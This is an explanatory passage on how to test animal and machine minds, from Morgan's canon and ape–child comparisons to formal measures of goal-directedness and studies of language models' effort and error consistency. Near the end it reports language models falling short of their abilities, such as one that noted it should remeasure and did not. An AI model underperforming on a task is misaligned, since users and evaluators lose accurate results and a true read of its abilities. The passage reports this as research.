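Ten years before the commission examined Hans, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against overestimating animals. Morgan's canon states that we should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. His example was Tony, a fox terrier that opened the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. According to Morgan, Tony first lifted the latch by accident and gradually learned to repeat the movement because it got him into the road, although a visitor might have thought he understood latches.

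According to *Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026), most researchers now read the canon as a preference for simple explanations. Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". It is also hard to say which explanation is simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) gives the example of chimpanzees that take account of what a rival can see when they compete for food. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call think it simpler to suppose that chimpanzees understand seeing than that they have learned a separate rule for every situation. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk reply that an animal can work out what others see only from their behaviour, so it is simpler to suppose that chimpanzees respond to the behaviour alone.

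Evolutionary history can favor the more sophisticated explanation. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, so if both behave alike, one shared, sophisticated process may require fewer evolutionary changes than two different ones. Halina suggests a narrower use of Morgan's canon. If researchers already know that a species can learn by association, they should rule out that explanation before inferring something more sophisticated. Associative learning is then the null model for that species and experiment, which is easier to defend than a general bias toward low estimates.

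A general bias of that kind produces its own mistakes. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls the refusal to consider that animals and humans may share a trait "anthropodenial", and the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss call the resulting error "anthropectomy". They argue that denying an ability an animal has is just as false as crediting it with one it lacks. Montañez's preference for missing a mind over imagining one would therefore need further justification, such as evidence that imagining one does more harm.

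Researchers sometimes also hold animals to a standard that people don't have to meet. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recalls primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that sceptics wanted proof that apes acquire their traditions by imitation or teaching, though nobody demands this proof for human traditions. In a 1999 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, an experimenter faced a container of food but looked above it. The chimpanzees still used the direction to find the food, while three-year-old children chose at random. The researchers concluded that the children understood more, because they had realised the experimenter wasn't attending to the container. They may have been right, but a scoring rule that credits children with more understanding whether they succeed or fail can't provide evidence that they understand more.

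### Apes and children on the same tasks

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports one of the largest direct comparisons of species. The researchers gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, which lived in sanctuaries or a care centre, and to 105 German children aged about two and a half. The battery has ten tasks about the physical world and six about other individuals. It takes three to five hours, spread over several days. The table shows the average share of correct responses in each part and in some of the tasks.

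| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach food | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking food when its container moves | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a noise to locate food | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing toward the cup with food | 72% | 74% | 73% |

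If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead in both parts. Herrmann and colleagues concluded instead that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which allow children to acquire the rest of human knowledge. They acknowledged that the human speciality might instead be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children also did better on three physical tasks that required them to understand a cause before acting.

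The percentages need some care. In a task with two choices, a subject that knows the answer in a share *k* of trials and guesses in the rest scores

*k* + ½(1 − *k*)

A score of 68% therefore corresponds to a *k* of 36%, which happens to equal the chimpanzees' raw score on the social tasks. The odds of guessing correctly vary across tasks in the real battery, but guessing was possible in 90% of the physical tasks and only 33% of the social ones. So the gap between 68% and 36% doesn't show that chimpanzees are worse at social tasks than at physical ones. Guessing is less of a problem when we compare two species on the same task.

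The task may not have been the same for apes and children. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, reviewed nine studies that compared the two directly, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues. They found that the groups usually differed not only in species but also in surroundings, relevant experience, recruitment, test procedure and age. The apes in Herrmann and colleagues' study were between 3 and 21 years old. Several social tasks also require pointing and showing, which European children experience daily but most captive apes grow up without.

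There is some direct evidence that these differences matter. In one study from the review, infants saw a toy less than 2 metres away, while apes saw food 6 metres away. About half the infants pointed from where they were, but every ape first moved closer. The researchers inferred that only humans gesture from a distance. When Leavens and colleagues put food about as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toy was from the infants, roughly half the chimpanzees gestured without moving closer. In another experiment, with 20 bonobos and chimpanzees matched by age and sex, those raised by people followed human directional cues much better than those raised in standard nurseries.

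Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, and earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no clear effect of replacing the human partner with another ape. The children were also shyer than the apes in a temperament test. This evidence makes it less likely that unfamiliar people explain the whole gap, but a comparison with apes that grew up with as much pointing as the children did is still needed.

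Researchers can test the effect of a cage by putting another species behind a barrier. In experiments on whether animals follow pointing, 99% of primates had been tested behind a barrier but fewer than 1% of dogs, which usually do better. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, therefore tested pet dogs in a child's playpen. In the first experiment, 31 dogs followed pointing about as well inside the pen as outside, though they more often made no choice when inside. In the second, 17 dogs outside the pen chose correctly more often than chance, while a similar group inside did not. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, so the barrier may account for some of the apes' difficulty but probably not all of it.

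The battery also gave odd results with other species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons performed much like apes, despite their smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for birds. Either these animals have abilities close to those of apes in the areas tested, or the battery is too coarse to detect the difference.

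### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues reported a larger survey that used much simpler tasks. They tested 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, dogs, elephants, rodents and birds. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then substituted a transparent tube, and the animal had to go to the end again instead of reaching for the visible food and hitting the side. In the other task, the animal found food in the same container several times, watched the experimenter move the food to another, and had to resist returning to the first.

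Species with larger absolute brain size tended to do better, as did primate species with more varied diets. Two years later, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube task to ravens, crows and jackdaws, and could not distinguish their performance from that of great apes, whose brains are many times larger. A few exceptions don't overturn a trend across dozens of species, but they mean that nobody can use brain size to predict how an untested species will perform.

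A more serious problem is that the tube may not measure self-control alone. In 2018, Jayden van Horik and colleagues tested young pheasants with a transparent tube and a transparent barrier. A bird's performance on one was a poor guide to its performance on the other, although both supposedly measured self-control. Experience with either obstacle also improved performance on the other, presumably because the birds had learned that something can be solid and invisible. An animal that has lived behind glass would have the same advantage. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) adds that older marmosets did worse on tasks of this kind only if they were not very curious. A low score can therefore come from inexperience or lack of interest as well as from poor self-control.

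### The mirror test

In the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, an animal first gets used to a mirror. The experimenter then puts a mark where the animal can see it only in the reflection. The animal passes if it uses the mirror to investigate the mark on its own body, and many researchers take passing as a sign of self-awareness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why a self-aware animal might fail the mirror test. Gorillas tend to avoid eye contact, which they treat as a threat, so they may not look at the mirror for long. Dogs rely more on smell than on sight. They fail the test but spend less time sniffing their own urine than that of other dogs, which suggests that they recognise their own scent. To pass, an animal must also care enough about an unexpected mark to touch it.

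The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off the skin of other fish, so it has good reason to care about a mark that looks like one. In a 2019 experiment, Masanori Kohda and colleagues put such a mark on wrasses. The fish tried to scrape it off when they had a mirror, but not when the mark was colourless or the mirror was absent. Critics objected that the fish might have felt the mark, or reacted as they would to a parasite on another fish. In 2022, the researchers addressed these objections with 14 new fish. All 14 scraped a brown mark when they had a mirror, and seeing another fish with the same mark did not make them scrape. Blue and green marks, which don't resemble parasites, had no effect.

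The controls are strong evidence that the fish used the mirror to find something on their own bodies, but researchers disagree about how much self-awareness this requires. On one view, passing the mirror test shows that an animal has a concept of itself. Cecilia Heyes and Povinelli have questioned whether passing shows that even a chimpanzee is aware of its own mind, since awareness of its body could be enough. De Waal treats self-awareness as a matter of degree and places the wrasse somewhere between animals that never make sense of a mirror and apes that use one to explore themselves. Kohda's group concluded that scientists should revise either their view of animal self-awareness or their view of the test.

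Accepting the test for apes but raising the standard for fish would make the result depend on what researchers already believed about each species. If a body map is enough to explain the wrasse's behaviour, it might also explain a chimpanzee's, and researchers would need a different experiment to show that the chimpanzee has more than a body map.

### Why a failure tells us so little

A pass and a failure usually provide different amounts of evidence. Suppose an animal with an ability still fails a test 60% of the time, because it is distracted or can't handle the equipment, and an animal without the ability fails 95% of the time. A pass is then 8 times as likely from an animal with the ability (40% against 5%), but a failure is only about 1.6 times as likely from an animal without it (95% against 60%). Better test design can make failures more informative. If better equipment reduces the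 able animal's failure rate to 10%, a failure becomes 9.5 times as likely from an animal without the ability.

Schubiger and colleagues list three conditions that a subject must meet before its score can reflect its thinking. It must be able to perceive the materials, handle them, and stay motivated, and each of these has caused problems. Most male marmosets can't tell red from green, so researchers use yellow and blue or black and white. Mouse lemurs are active at night, so researchers test them under infrared light. Some failures that look like poor reasoning have other causes. *Comparing the Performances of Apes* describes a task in which the subject has to add water to a tube to float a peanut up from the bottom. Children could pour the water from a jug, but apes had to spit it in, which took several mouthfuls. Eleven apes spat water into the tube, but only five spat enough to bring the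 peanut within reach.

The same problem can be much harder in one form than in another. In the original trap-tube task, an animal must use a stick to push food out of a tube without letting it fall into a hole. Apes did better when the tube was wide enough for them to rake the food toward themselves, and chimpanzees did better still when they could use a finger instead of a stick. A researcher who used only the original task might have concluded that the apes didn't understand the hole.

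Motivation is harder to control, because more appetising food can improve or worsen performance. Baboons and macaques were better at choosing the larger of two quantities of tokens than of raisins, probably because they found it hard to think about raisins without grabbing them. Capuchin monkeys did better with food than with tokens. The odds of a lucky guess also affect performance. Marmosets did better in a memory task with nine containers than with two, perhaps because a guess was no longer right half the time.

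Rearing can also have lasting effects. Chimpanzees that had spent their first two years in impoverished conditions did worse as adults on a task that required them to reverse a learned choice, even after six years in the same facility as the others. But in another study, mother-raised and nursery-raised chimpanzees performed similarly on 13 tasks from the primate battery, so a tester can't apply one standard correction for upbringing.

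Controls can narrow down why an animal passes or fails a test. Suppose a chimpanzee ignores a person who points at one of two cups. If it takes food that is in plain view, it can see and wants the reward. If it succeeds when the cups are farther apart, the two cups may have been distracting it from the pointing hand. In one experiment, chimpanzees did badly when a person looked at a cup in front of them, but much better when the person was already looking at it as the chimpanzees came in. They may just have walked in the direction of the person's gaze, so their success needs a control too. In another experiment, marmosets had to remember where food was after longer and longer delays. When the researchers repeated the no-delay version at the end, the monkeys did worse than they had at the start, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been boredom.

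### General factors in animals

If an animal's scores on different tasks rise and fall together, they might reflect a general factor like *g* in people. Schubiger and colleagues describe growing evidence for such a factor in rodents and dogs, and in some studies of tamarins, chimpanzees and orangutans. Other primate studies found none. The tests may be partly responsible for these mixed results, since few researchers have checked whether an animal gets similar scores when retested. In one study that did, chimpanzees' overall performance on 13 tasks stayed fairly stable over two years.

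A correlation between scores can also have causes other than intelligence. Bolder apes in Herrmann and colleagues' study did better on physical tasks, so a few timid animals could score low on all of those tasks and make the scores correlate. Poor eyesight or a dislike of the experimenter would have a similar effect. Testers can partly rule out such explanations in people by using many different tests and asking subjects about their difficulties, but with animals they have to measure attention and temperament separately.

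Even a sound general factor within a species doesn't provide a scale for comparing species. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* scores 99 chimpanzees by converting each animal's result on a task to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average, and then averaging the z-scores. This is a reasonable way to compare chimpanzees with each other. But a group's average z-score is zero by definition, so if researchers scored ravens against ravens in the same way, the average raven would get the same score as the average chimpanzee.

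Raw scores avoid that problem but depend on which tasks the tester includes. In the primate battery, chimpanzees average 72% and children 40% across stick use and tracking moving containers. Children average about 86% and chimpanzees about 35% across copying a solution and understanding what someone is trying to do. The tester would need a reason to weight one pair of tasks more heavily that doesn't depend on the results. The comparison would also need measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same ability in the same way in each species, which is hard to establish when the subjects differ in their hands, eyes and upbringing.

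Researchers have also looked for a general factor by comparing species averages. Across many tasks, lemurs and their relatives tend to do worst and great apes best, and brain size predicts a primate species' overall score. This is better evidence for a scale, at least among primates. But it conflicts with the close match between monkeys and apes on the primate battery, and with the psychologist Euan Macphail's view that non-human primates do not differ much in general ability. The scale applies only to the kind of animals that researchers sampled, just as we can learn little about calculators from correlations among language models. Many comparative psychologists have stopped asking which species is smarter and now ask how each one solves the problems it faces.

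### Animal tests for machines

Animal research appeals to people who want to test machines because its tasks don't need language and often include the necessary controls. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo criticise it because the link between a task and an ability usually rests on experience with the task rather than on a formal definition of the ability. They mention a partial exception, experiments on which grammars different species can recognise. In these, researchers define the grammar mathematically before deciding how to present it to a bird or a monkey.

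The Animal-AI environment recreates many of the classic tasks in a simulated arena. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes the first version, in which researchers could arrange seven kinds of object, such as walls, ramps and food. The program under test controls a simple body that moves around the arena looking for food. The environment's designers used it for a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, in which developers trained their programs without seeing the test tasks. This made it harder to build a procedure for each question, as Sanghi and Dowe had done for IQ tests.

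*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and Cheke, 2023) describes a later version that is also more engaging for people to play. Its testbed has 900 tasks. Some require little more than moving to visible food, while others require going round a transparent barrier, remembering food that has disappeared behind a wall, or using an object as a tool. The researchers tested several learning programs, including Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model.

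In 2022, some of the same researchers compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs from the competition. The two groups did about equally well on simple navigation, but the children were much better at detours, at finding food by ruling out places where it couldn't be, and at keeping track of hidden food. Both groups did badly on tool use. The simple tasks used the same controls and view of the arena, so the programs' trouble with hidden food can't be due only to an inability to steer or see.

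The comparison still has the problem that Leavens and colleagues found in studies of apes. The children had years of experience with real objects, while most of the programs had learned only in the arena. The children were better prepared for these tasks, which could be due to their experience, a better way of learning, or both. Comparisons with animals are even less direct. A crow that gets food from a real tube and a program that gets it from a simulated one have solved similar problems, but with different bodies, senses and rewards.

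Machines can also rely on unintended clues, as Clever Hans did. In 2019, researchers found that an image classifier recognised photographs of horses partly by a caption in the corner, because many of the horse pictures it had learned from came from the same source. As with Hans, accuracy on ordinary examples hid this reliance until testers removed the clue. This control is easier with a machine than with an animal, because a tester can run the same program on thousands of altered images without it tiring or learning from them.

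Language models can take the Animal-AI tests too. In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues gave tasks from the testbed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received pictures of the arena and replied with written commands to move or turn. Without any special training, the models could complete some of the tasks, but the children did better overall. All three models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do. The method would work just as well with newer ones. If a model failed to find hidden food, the testers could check whether it reached visible food with the same commands, to tell whether it had lost track of the food or had trouble steering.

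## Inferring goals from observed behaviour

A tester who hides food from a program trained to collect it knows what the program should be looking for. An observer of an unfamiliar system has only a record of its actions, and must infer from it whether the system was pursuing a goal. Computer scientists have long studied an easier problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the system has a goal and looks for the reward function that best explains its actions. Two more recent methods also check whether a goal explains the actions better than an account without one.

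### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It describes the same record of behaviour once as the work of a device and once as the actions of an agent with a goal. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain that path. The goal description works better for the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network is a fixed rule from positions to moves, but writing the rule down would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

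There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so the observer averages over them:

1. Give each device *d* a weight w_d, so that the weights add up to 1. Calculate the probability that it would produce the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs. The weighted average of these probabilities is M_d.
2. For each goal *u*, work out the best actions in every situation. Suppose that the agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, since nobody knows how often the agent makes mistakes.
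3. Give each goal a weight w_u and average again, which gives M_g.
4. Apply Bayes' rule, with equal prior probabilities for agent and device:

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The speck in its channel of water, which took eight steps out of ten toward the lamp, is a simple case. An agent with an unknown error rate would produce that exact record with probability

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)⁸ ε² dε = 1/495

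A wanderer would produce this record with probability 1/1,024, so the record favours the agent by about 2.1 to 1. The earlier figure was higher, at 4.4 to 1, because the observer knew that a seeker takes the correct step 90% of the time. Against a drifter whose probability of stepping right is also unknown, the integral is the same, so the odds are again even.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small maze with four coloured balloons, which were the only candidate goals. The devices could react only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, a device can face 24 situations, and there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) ways to assign a move to each. The observer initially treats all four moves as equally likely in every situation, so the first response has a probability of 1/4. If the same situation comes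 up again, the same response has a probability of 2/5, and if the device repeats it, the probability rises to 1/2 the next time.

The table gives the negative log likelihood of each run, −ln P(record). Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 200 million to 1 for device |
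| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaching a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it is stronger evidence of agency than the direct route. The balloon it led to was hard to reach, which outweighed the detours, and a longer record also contains more evidence.

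The random run shows that the method picks the better of two descriptions even when both are poor. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either description's score. The verdict is correct because a system that moves at random counts as a device, but a 92% probability of a device doesn't mean the method has found a useful rule.

A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. The calculation did not test whether its goal was to avoid walls, because that was not one of the four candidate goals.

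In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. For an agent with a single fixed goal, half of this journey is a mistake. The agent description scored 92.14 and the device description 64.49, which gives odds of about a trillion to one in favour of a device. Baker and colleagues had pointed out in 2009 that people often change their minds partway, so Orseau and colleagues also tried agents that can switch goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The agent score fell to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. Allowing for switches adds little to the agent description if they are rare. If a system changed its goal every few steps, the list of goals would become almost as long as the record of its moves, and the agent description would lose its advantage.

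### Devices that contain planners

The devices in the maze were deliberately simple. To test any system, an observer would want to include every computable device. The natural way to weight them is Solomonoff's prior, which gives a device with an ℓ-bit description a weight of 2^(−ℓ), much as Legg and Hutter weighted environments. The observer can weight goals in the same way.

But some computable devices are planners. Suppose that a general planning program takes *c* bits. Adding a description of the goal *u*, which takes ℓ(*u*) bits, turns it into a device of *c* + ℓ(*u*) bits that acts exactly like an agent with that goal. The device mixture then contains a copy of every agent, with 2^(−*c*) times its weight in the agent mixture:

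M_d ≥ 2^(−*c*) M_g, and so M_g / M_d ≤ 2^*c*

The odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^*c*, however long the record becomes. This limit depends on the length of a planner on the chosen reference machine, not on the system under observation.

Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior instead, which also penalises a program for the time it takes to run. This lowers the weight of a device that contains a planner, because its planning adds to its running time. The agent description is not penalised for planning time, so if every device can also be redescribed as an agent with some odd goal, the opposite problem arises and everything may look like an agent. To counter this, they propose penalising goals more heavily, for example with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), which reduces the weight of a 20-bit goal by a further factor of about a million. They offer this only as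 an example and did not test it in the maze, so it is unclear how large the penalty should be.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying each system as an agent or a device. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how well a given utility function predicts a system's decisions.

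In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can see the cheese and makes one move. Its assumed utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because the mouse may be good or bad at pursuing it. For each level of average utility the mouse could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy with the highest entropy that reaches it. This is the most random way to be that successful, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For the mouse, these policies have the form

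P(toward the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

A β of 0 gives random moves, a large β gives a mouse that nearly always goes for the cheese, and a negative β gives one that avoids it. The score uses whichever β predicts the actual mouse best, and compares its predictions with random guessing among the *n* available actions:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(action) − ln(1/*n*)]

If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8. The score is

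0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

Scores are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always turns left scores 0, although it is perfectly predictable. It gets the cheese half the time, and the most random policy with that success rate is a coin flip, which predicts the mouse's turns no better than chance.

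A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be accidental, and they mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

The measure provably gives the same score if all the utilities are multiplied by the same non-zero number or have the same constant added to them. This matters because the scale and zero point of utilities are arbitrary. With an earlier method from inverse reinforcement learning, the same mouse would look more goal-directed if the observer doubled the utility assigned to the cheese.

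The score is 0 for random behaviour, and its maximum is the sum of ln(number of options) over all the decisions. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the only optimal policy. The maximum is about 0.69 for one choice between two options and 6.9 for ten such choices. Scores from tasks of different sizes are therefore not on a common scale, which a universal test would need.

Finally, a system scores 0 for any utility it cannot affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a maze with no cheese. A mouse that searches the maze for cheese gets the same score as a mouse that doesn't care about cheese, so a score of 0 may simply mean that the mouse had no chance to reveal its goal.

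When the goal is unknown, the observer calculates the score for every utility function in a chosen class and keeps the highest score. If the mouse cares only about whether it gets the cheese, there are three cases to try: it likes cheese, dislikes it or is indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best function, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the highest score.

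They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it a square too far. They calculated the scores of optimal policies as they enlarged the goal from one square to four:

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
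| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the true reward therefore mostly falls as the region grows. The score stays high when the utility function is unknown, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. The method can therefore find a goal that explains the behaviour very well but isn't the one the agent was optimising.

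In a separate experiment, a policy that departed from the best action 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the true reward. The score was probably low because, under MEG's assumptions, a skilled agent is especially unlikely to make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas this policy was as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. The same policy scored 26.1 when the utility was treated as unknown. A system whose mistakes don't fit the assumed pattern may look much less goal-directed than it is.

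MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. An observer who suspects that a system has a plan for next week can therefore look for signs of it tomorrow. But a high score for tomorrow's outcome doesn't show whether the system wants that outcome for its own sake or as a means to a later one.

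### Allowing any utility function

The measure is useful only if the observer restricts the class of utility functions. For any deterministic policy, even a fixed jumble of moves, one can define a utility function that subtracts 1 for every move that differs from the policy's. Only that policy loses nothing, so it is the only optimal policy and, by the result on limits, gets the maximum score. Every deterministic system, including a clock, would then count as goal-directed as possible. A system's score therefore depends on which utility functions the observer rules out.

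MacDermott and colleagues rule out utility functions that refer to the system's own actions. The utility can depend on where the mouse ends up, for example, but not on which way it turned. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. The restriction excludes the jumble in many cases, but not everything we would want it to. A speck that always steps right, wherever the lamp is, is optimal for a utility function that is higher for positions further to the right.

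Another option is to penalise complicated utility functions. A utility function that rewards one random sequence of 100 moves in four directions takes about 200 bits to write down. Predicting all 100 moves saves 200 bits compared with guessing, so a penalty of one bit per bit of description cancels the gain. "Reach the green balloon" takes far fewer bits and can predict just as many moves. However, "always step right" is short both as a rule and as a goal, so a penalty can't distinguish the two. The observer has to compare the goal with a device description, as Orseau and colleagues do.

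In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) generate random reward functions by drawing the reward for every possible move independently from the range −1 to 1. They then ask how many of these functions a policy is optimal for. Some policies are optimal for many more than others, and these count as more coherent. This method avoids picking a goal, but researchers must still choose how to draw the rewards, and a direct calculation is intractable.

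Even a sensible class of candidate goals can contain several that fit the behaviour equally well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. All of these possibilities can produce the same run through the maze. Goals are even harder to infer when there is a second mouse. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and the observer can't tell which without also modelling what each mouse expects of the other.

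More observations of the same kind would not necessarily reveal a system's goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's actions in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides those actions. One response is to change the environment and see whether the system adapts, which is how Kenton and colleagues identify agents in causal models.

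### Ability and effort in language models

The observer usually knows a language model's goal because it is in the instructions. It is harder to tell whether a model that fails was unable to do the task or didn't fully use its abilities. MEG can't distinguish these cases, since a clumsy mouse and a half-hearted one may both reach the cheese 80% of the time.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by measuring ability separately. They define goal-directedness as

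(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. The model scores 2/3 because it achieves 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choices. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

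In one of their tasks, the model was given three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging repeated readings reduces this error, typically from about 0.8 cm for one reading of an 8 cm block to about 0.4 cm for four. To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers also gave it a separate task where it only had to estimate one block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors from this separate task to the true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully as it can.

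The evaluation covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and the ranking of the models was similar across four tasks.

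A model could also be more capable but less goal-directed. When the models had to plan two equal towers and then build them despite random disturbances, none did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building when that was its only task, but it did no better than the others on the whole task, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

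Everitt and colleagues also checked whether conversation length explained the results, since models often get worse as a conversation gets longer. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length can't be the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

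The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it holds back on both, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. Developers also train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead of the goal in its instructions. A low score therefore doesn't show a general lack of goals. All eight models are now old, but the method would work with newer ones.

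A model can also use all its abilities and still fail because it is mistaken about its situation. Arghal and colleagues examined this using the maps they had decoded from inside their maze-solving model. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the errors came from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the matches may be coincidences, since a maze often has more than one optimal move. Over all moves, the real maze also predicted the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did, so the map is at best a rough guide to what the model believed.

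### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A simpler way to check a model's ability is to run the same task many times. *Capable but Unreliable (2026)* argues that if a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at a task, it has the ability, and chance must have caused the failures. A model that fails every time in much the same way probably lacks the ability.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to ask whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they pursue no stable goal. They split the error into two parts:

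error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on tests of science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was due to variance. This was also true when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no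 more consistent and possibly less so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they are more likely to behave erratically than to pursue a stable wrong goal.

This is good evidence about how these models made mistakes, but weaker evidence about their goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question probably has a false belief rather than a goal of its own. Inconsistent results can also come from a steady goal, as when a chess novice tries to win every game but loses each one in a different way. Most of the tests also had a clear right answer and gave the models little incentive to aim for anything else. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to matter more where developers have trained a model on a badly chosen objective.

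### Goals that drift

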